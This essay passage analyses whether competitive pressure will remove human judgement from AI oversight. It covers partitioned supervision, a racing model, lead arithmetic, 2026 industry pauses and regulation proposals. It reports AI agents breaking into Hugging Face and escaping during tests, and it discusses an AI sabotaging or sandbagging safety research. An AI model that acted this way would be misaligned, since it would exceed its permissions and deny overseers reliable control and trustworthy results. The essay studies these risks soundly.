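Sometimes a question can't be split into smaller ones, but the knowledge needed to judge it is divided among specialists. A heart specialist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be sure it isn't a heart condition. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure an AI's accuracy from such partial answers.

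Suppose a diagnosis has four possible answers, each belonging to a different specialty. For each case, the developer picks one of the four specialists at random and asks whether the condition belongs to their field. A yes reveals the correct answer, while a no rules out a random one of the three wrong answers.

An AI with the right diagnosis will never have chosen the answer that the specialist ruled out. An AI with a wrong diagnosis will have chosen it a third of the time. So the AI's true error rate is three times the rate at which specialists rule out its answer. In general, if there are K possible answers (this K has nothing to do with the one in debate) and q is the share of cases in which the AI avoided the answer that was ruled out, then

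estimated accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

Specialists can rule out one answer in each of 300 cases without diagnosing any of the patients. If the AI had chosen the ruled-out answer in 20 of those cases, q is 280/300 and the estimate is 3 × 280/300 − 2 = 80%.

Each no carries less information than a full diagnosis, so the developer needs more of them. To match the precision of 100 full diagnoses, it needs

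100 × (1 + (K − 2) / accuracy)

With four possible answers and an accuracy of 80%, the developer would need 350 judgements that each rule out one answer. If ruling out a condition takes ten minutes and a full diagnosis takes a panel of four specialists an hour, then at $100 an hour these judgements would cost about $5,800, compared with $40,000 for full diagnoses. With 16 possible answers and an accuracy of 20%, the developer would need 7,100 judgements, at a cost of about $118,000. The method is therefore cheapest when the AI is already accurate and there are few possible answers.

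Yin and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiments. A model sorting medical abstracts by type of disease reached 70.4% accuracy with full labels, 68.8% with ruled-out answers and 69.7% with a combination of the two. On a small set of financial reports from 16 industries, accuracy was 19.4% with full labels and 10.8% with ruled-out answers, with a very large margin of error.

They also used the partial answers to guide an automatic search for better ways to organise several AI calls into one system. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks, though the researchers tried two scoring methods and reported the better one.

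No specialists took part. The researchers generated the partial answers from the correct ones, so every "no" was reliable. Real specialists may be unsure, and their fields overlap. The method also estimates only average accuracy across many cases. It can help a developer choose between two models, but it can't show whether a particular city's transport plan is sound.

### What keeps the human cost low

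Each design saves human time only under certain conditions.

| Design | What people do | What must be true for the cost to stay low |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification with distillation | Split one question and combine the answers | M's errors don't build up from level to level, so people needn't check the lower ones |
| Debate down one branch | Judge one small claim | The honest AI can find the false claim at every split |
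| Doubly-efficient debate | Judge one step, possibly with many raters | The AI can write out the full argument in steps people can judge, and small shifts in their answers hardly affect the result |
| Prover–estimator debate | Judge one small claim | True answers have stable arguments, the AI knows whether each claim is true, and training doesn't need too many debates |
| Proof by a single AI | Check a sample of answers | The result survives a small share of wrong answers |
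| AI judge with a critic | Check that the judge is reliable | The critic is better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge tests what it says |
| Partitioned supervision | Rule out answers in their own field | Specialists are reliable, there are few possible answers, and the AI is usually right |

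## Whether competition will remove the human

A method that makes human judgement cheap may still fail if rivals won't pay for any. The most pessimistic argument about keeping people in AI training is that competition will remove them, whatever individual developers would prefer. It has four premises:

1. Root human judgement makes a developer slower or its product worse.
2. Customers and investors don't reward the benefits of human judgement enough to make up for this.
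3. Developers who bear the cost lose ground to those who don't.
4. No law or agreement makes every developer bear it.

If all four are true, developers who keep humans in oversight will either give them up or fall behind, and the most advanced systems will come from companies that have automated their oversight. This could happen even if every developer would rather keep human judgement.

Paul Christiano made a broader version of the argument in *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment* in February 2017. He wrote that no developer can adopt an uncompetitive alignment method alone, because by default whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe will build the most efficient systems. He thought regulation might prevent this but would be hard to enforce within a country and harder between countries, since a less careful country could overtake one that held back its industry.

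The argument needs all four premises. If each had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the whole argument would have only about a 41% chance of being sound. But the premises are probably linked. For instance, a law that bound everyone would also protect careful developers from falling behind competitors.

### What people do in an AI company

People can judge the outputs a model learns from, direct the research, or decide whether a finished model is fit to release. A company can automate one of these jobs and keep people in the others. It might train a model using only AI judges and still have its board approve the release. Or it might let AI agents write nearly all its code while paying doctors to compare medical answers.

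The human judgement at the root of oversight comes mostly from the people who judge outputs. Some comes from the people who direct research, because they choose the tests, principles and rubrics that AI judges apply. The people who approve releases act too late to shape what the model has learned, unless they refuse a release and the model goes back for more training. Most of the public evidence from 2026 is about research and releases, so it is only indirect evidence of what will happen to the people who judge outputs.

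### Whether people have to slow the work down

For a large developer, the time human judgement takes matters more than the money it costs, but work can sometimes continue while people judge it.

In his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes one way to avoid the wait. AI systems keep doing research while people evaluate the results as they appear and step in only if they find a problem. Suppose people take three weeks to review each project and find a serious problem in one project out of ten. Over ten projects, a developer who waits for every review loses 30 weeks, while one who carries on loses only the three weeks of work thrown away after the bad review.

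This is safe only if the faulty work can't do lasting harm before the review. A flawed experiment is easy to discard, but if an agent has broken into another company's computers, the damage is already done. So keeping people involved probably slows things down somewhat, but how much depends heavily on how much of the work is reversible.

### What customers, staff and investors reward

A customer can see a model's answers but not who judged the answers it learned from. A company that dismissed its human judges would save time and money immediately, and might keep its reputation until something went wrong.

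Investors seem to reward speed. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that money steers the development of new technologies, and that a race for market share and investment is likely to lead to the worst outcomes. The Cyprus Mail reports that OpenAI and Anthropic released models quickly in part because they hoped to sell shares to the public. When OpenAI launched its model Astra in September 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that more capable models are harder to understand, but the company didn't delay the release. Later that month it was considering a funding round that would double its valuation to $1.5 trillion.

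Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the market can also reward caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top" in which responsible companies attract the best staff and rivals copy them. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the effect but worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to get hired by Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much it matters to recruits.

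A little evidence suggests that investors will tolerate delay. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next model, and Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) reports that the company's shares rose 5% that day. Anthropic had warned investors before its stock-market debut that it would have to balance safety against commercial interests. But the shares had been trading for only about a week and had been volatile, so one day's rise is very weak evidence.

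Failures are expensive, which is the best objection to the claim that the market ignores safety. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in September that developers face "significant liability" if their models cause harm and so have a strong reason to prevent it. California sued OpenAI two months later. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general counted 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, including one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

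Liability works only to the extent that the developer pays for the harm. Suppose that removing human judges would save a company $1 billion but raise the chance of a disaster from 1% to 4%. If a disaster would cost the company $20 billion, the extra risk costs it $600 million on average, and removing the judges looks profitable. But if the disaster would also cost everyone else $80 billion, the extra risk costs society as a whole $3 billion on average. Mowshowitz considers liability vital but doubts that it is enough on its own, because the incentives don't line up. Amodei also wants regulation in addition to liability.

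A company that fears lawsuits may not spend more on human judgement either. It could buy better automatic monitoring, or stop its agents from reaching the internet during tests. Those might be the right responses to a break-in, but they would leave the training signal as automated as before.

### A race in which caution costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of how competition affects safety. In it, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum μ (mu), and each chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score wins, where

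score = c − s

The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. More safety therefore makes a team less likely to win, but makes its AI more likely to succeed if the team wins.

A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team is as happy with a rival's success as with its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

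Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety. Teams might get there gradually, as each cuts its precautions a little in response to cuts by the others.

The calculation is short if no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose every team has chosen the same safety level s, and one team cuts its own by a small amount δ (delta). Its chance of winning rises by δ/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it now runs an extra risk δ of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s × e / μ = 1/n, so

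s = μ / (e × n)

or s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. More teams or more enmity lower the level of safety, and a higher μ raises it, because capability then matters more than skimping on precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. For μ = 2 and maximum enmity, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

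| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Better information makes disaster more likely, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut its precautions. When all capabilities are public, the leader always wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the next team divided by the enmity between teams, e (up to a maximum of 1). With a lead of 0.3 and maximum enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% risk of disaster.

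Lower enmity reduces the risk in every case. Halving it cuts the five-team risks from 60% to 20%, 67% to 44%, and 67% to 45%. Extra teams usually increase the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and μ is high. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams in the race.

The model also gives a reason to reduce how much human judgement slows development. If safety slowed teams half as much, the score would be c − s/2, which has the same effect as doubling μ. With no information, maximum enmity and μ starting at 1, this would reduce the risk from 80% to 60% for five teams and from 50% to zero for two.

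These numbers aren't forecasts for real companies, because the model has a single winner and leaves out lawsuits, smaller accidents and customers who prefer a safer product. It also treats all safety work as slowing a team down, although some human judgement improves the product. The model does show that a race can push every team to take more risk even though they all consider disaster the worst outcome.

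### How much delay a lead can cover

A developer who is ahead can spend some of its lead on human judgement. The largest delay it can afford, as a share of the project, is

lead / length of the project

Suppose a project takes 24 months and the developer has a four-month lead. A 10% delay adds 2.4 months and leaves the developer 1.6 months ahead, while a 25% delay adds six months and puts the developer two months behind. A delay of about 17% would use up the whole lead.

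Real leads may be shorter. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), a critical account of Amodei's November essay, reports his view that the leading US developers are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months. With a three-month lead, the limit for a 24-month project falls to 12.5%. Anthropic's six-week delay, which Amodei called "very substantial", would use up nearly half of that lead.

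Leads also shrink when AI speeds up everyone's work. If two developers both become twice as fast, a four-month lead becomes a two-month lead. A human review that takes 2.4 months would take just as long as before, so a leader that could once have finished it and stayed ahead would now fall behind.

But falling behind a rival doesn't necessarily ruin a company. Several developers can sell AI at the same time, and a customer may stay with a supplier whose model is two months out of date. The threshold matters most if the leader can stop others from catching up. In an ordinary market, a developer might accept a small alignment tax and somewhat lower sales for years.

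### What the companies are automating

Developers openly plan to hand over more of their research to AI. Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, quotes OpenAI's claim of "strong progress" towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Anthropic's statement that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. She expects that the people in charge will end up reading AI-written reports on experiments that AI ran, because the companies want far more AI researchers than people could watch. Work that once took two years might take two weeks, at least according to an AI-written summary.

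Her reading of the plans seems fair, but the plans are mainly about who does the research. A company could automate its researchers and still collect human judgements to train its models. The danger to root human judgement is that automated researchers might also choose the graders, write the rubrics and decide when human labels are no longer worth buying. People would then have given up choosing the standards as well as doing the programming, perhaps without anyone deciding to.

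Full automation had not happened by late 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR found the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. But according to Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. He added that Anthropic had removed a lot from the published report, which makes METR's conclusions harder for others to check.

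A change in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is more direct evidence of competitive pressure. Anthropic had pledged in the policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. This closely matches the race model, in which the leader's safety depends on how far ahead it is. But the pledge was about whether to develop models at all, and Anthropic could keep or remove human judges under either version of the policy.

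In July 2026, 1,171 employees from across the industry signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to set the pace of automated AI development. The signatories include Amodei, Pachocki and Jan Leike, who should know how strong the pressure is. They might also prefer rules for everyone to a sacrifice by their own company, but the argument about competition predicts that preference.

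### What slowing down has cost so far

Developers have nevertheless accepted some delay without being legally required to. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The pause lasted two weeks, which is about 12% of a four-month lead. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months.

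The pauses are good evidence that failures can make a developer slow down, but both came after something had gone wrong. OpenAI acknowledged that it had intentionally left its safeguards off during the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, suggested that running models with such safeguards off and doing too little adversarial testing may have contributed to some of the recent incidents. He also called the AI tools that investigators used to review the agents' records "super, super unreliable". If he is right about the tools, a developer that has let its human expertise decline may take longer to recover from the next failure.

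Anthropic's postponement is different because, according to Amodei, it did not follow an incident. The company moved the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety and security work and that more than 100 others would follow.

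Competitors kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four advanced models between mid-October and 18 November, and OpenAI's newest model by early December was GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*. Anthropic had also released two new models in November, shortly before Amodei announced the delay, so it is too early to tell whether the company lost any customers because of the delay.

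Karpf wrote in September that Anthropic was winning the AI race and had just posted two profitable quarters in a row. A delay by a company in that position fits the race model, in which a leader gives up some of its lead for safety. A company that kept slow human oversight even though it was behind would be stronger evidence against the argument.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also only partly kept their promises to let in outside evaluators. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match it. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the scheme falls short of Altman's pledge. He thinks both companies have given less access than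 they promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect.

These evaluators get closer to the training signal than the people who approve releases. ITPro reports that OpenAI will share training data and source code where an evaluation needs them. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models while they train. The evaluators could find out how much of the training still depends on human judgement, and whether AI judges have begun to reward the wrong things. But they audit the training rather than supply its judgements, so a company could welcome them and still fully automate its oversight.

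### Rules that would bind everyone

If every developer has to keep human judgement in its oversight, doing so no longer puts any of them at a disadvantage. Such a requirement is the best answer to the argument that competition will remove the human, but so far it is mostly hypothetical.

In September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside evaluator, and a committee of the company's board. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. It appoints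 no common auditor and sets no single testing method.

A company could meet the accord's terms while fully automating oversight during training. The four layers put people on the board committee and the internal team, but they don't require anyone to judge the outputs a model learns from. Any company can also withdraw, and Amodei argues that the public would be in danger if even one company went back on its voluntary commitments.

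In November, Amodei proposed stronger rules, including independent testing, evaluators inside companies, and government power to block training or use when a model's safeguards are inadequate for its abilities. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors, to give people time to study it.

Anthropic plans to try a wait of only 14 days on its own. The difference makes sense if competition limits what one company can do. Fourteen days is about 15% of a three-month lead, while 90 days is all of it. (The real loss would be smaller, because a company could do other work during the wait. Anthropic also exempts safety research from its own version.)

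A US law would not bind Chinese developers. If four successive models each had to wait 90 days, and each wait held up all other work, US companies would lose about a year, which is the upper end of what Amodei considers the usual US lead over China. To preserve that lead, he wants stricter limits on exports of chips and chip-making equipment. President Trump argues instead that strict rules would help China catch up. Yet China has proposed safety rules of its own, including outside testing, so Chinese developers might not avoid all the burdens that US developers would face.

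Congress may also act too late. Amodei (2026) observed in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that legislation can take several years, and that in that time AI could go from a toy to a system as capable as a country full of geniuses. Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, which may improve the chances of a law. But Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

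Amodei's critics also disagree with one another. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, wrote that Amodei had thought about how to align AI but not how to align the officials who would control it. He also expects complicated rules to protect the companies that can afford the most lawyers. Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, thinks the proposals are too weak. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control.

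None of these proposals would directly protect human judgement at the root of oversight, but a rule that did could be fairly cheap. It might require developers to test their AI judges against fresh human judgements on a random sample, and let outside evaluators check the results. A test using 6,100 expert judgements would cost about $600,000, adding 0.06% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but 6% to the cost of a $10 million one. Le Pogam's worry about small companies would therefore apply unless the rule covered only the largest projects.

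Governments would need to measure progress in order to enforce limits on it. OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time, a measure of how well they predict text, and suggested using it to guide the pace. In the race model, revealing capabilities makes teams take more risks. But the model doesn't include agreements, and rivals are unlikely to keep an agreement if they can't tell whether the others are keeping it too. Information about precautions would probably do more good than information about capabilities, because it would reassure a careful developer that its rivals were taking similar precautions.

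Even an effective law would not remove all the pressure to automate. Christiano has guessed that about a third of the problem would remain without competition, because people want the benefits of new technology soon. A developer with no rivals might still remove its human judges to bring a medical breakthrough forward by a year.

### When slow safety work adds risk

Keeping people in every job could itself be dangerous. Carlsmith fears that AI will greatly speed up work on making models more capable, while making them safe still depends on "slow, scarce humans". Those people would run out of time unless safety needed very little work or developers held back their progress on capabilities.

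Suppose a new model takes 12 months to build and its safety work takes nine months, so the safety work is ready first. AI then cuts the building time to three months, but people still need nine months for each model's safety work and can handle only one model at a time. After a year, the company has built four models and finished the safety work on one. It could slow building to nine months per model, which competition discourages, or use AI to do the safety work in three months.

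Carlsmith therefore wants to automate alignment research, as long as it can be done safely. His goal is AI that does this research at least as well as the best human experts. He distinguishes this from a "hand-off", where people no longer play any meaningful part in keeping the research safe or good. AIs could do the research much faster than people, and even much better, while people still supervised them.

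Carlsmith is most optimistic about research that experiments or mathematical proofs can check. The automated researchers that beat human ideas on ten faults in small models did this kind of work, with benchmarks that people had chosen. Conceptual research is harder to automate safely because people evaluate it mainly by thinking about it, and experts already disagree about which existing work is good. He hopes that automated experiments will produce better ways to evaluate conceptual research.

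An AI that wanted power might sabotage the safety research or deliberately do it badly. If the company replaced slow people with such a system, it would get more safety research but have less reason to trust that research. Carlsmith considers this a very serious way the plan could fail. He also leaves open how large a part people should play in practice, since that means weighing extra safety against lost competitiveness.

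His argument for keeping people in oversight also supports moving some of them to different checks. An expert who spends the week comparing answers that a program could mark has no time to look for sabotage in an automated researcher's results. If a company has only a few such experts, insisting on human judgement for the easy comparisons could leave nobody to check the work that determines whether the next model is safe.
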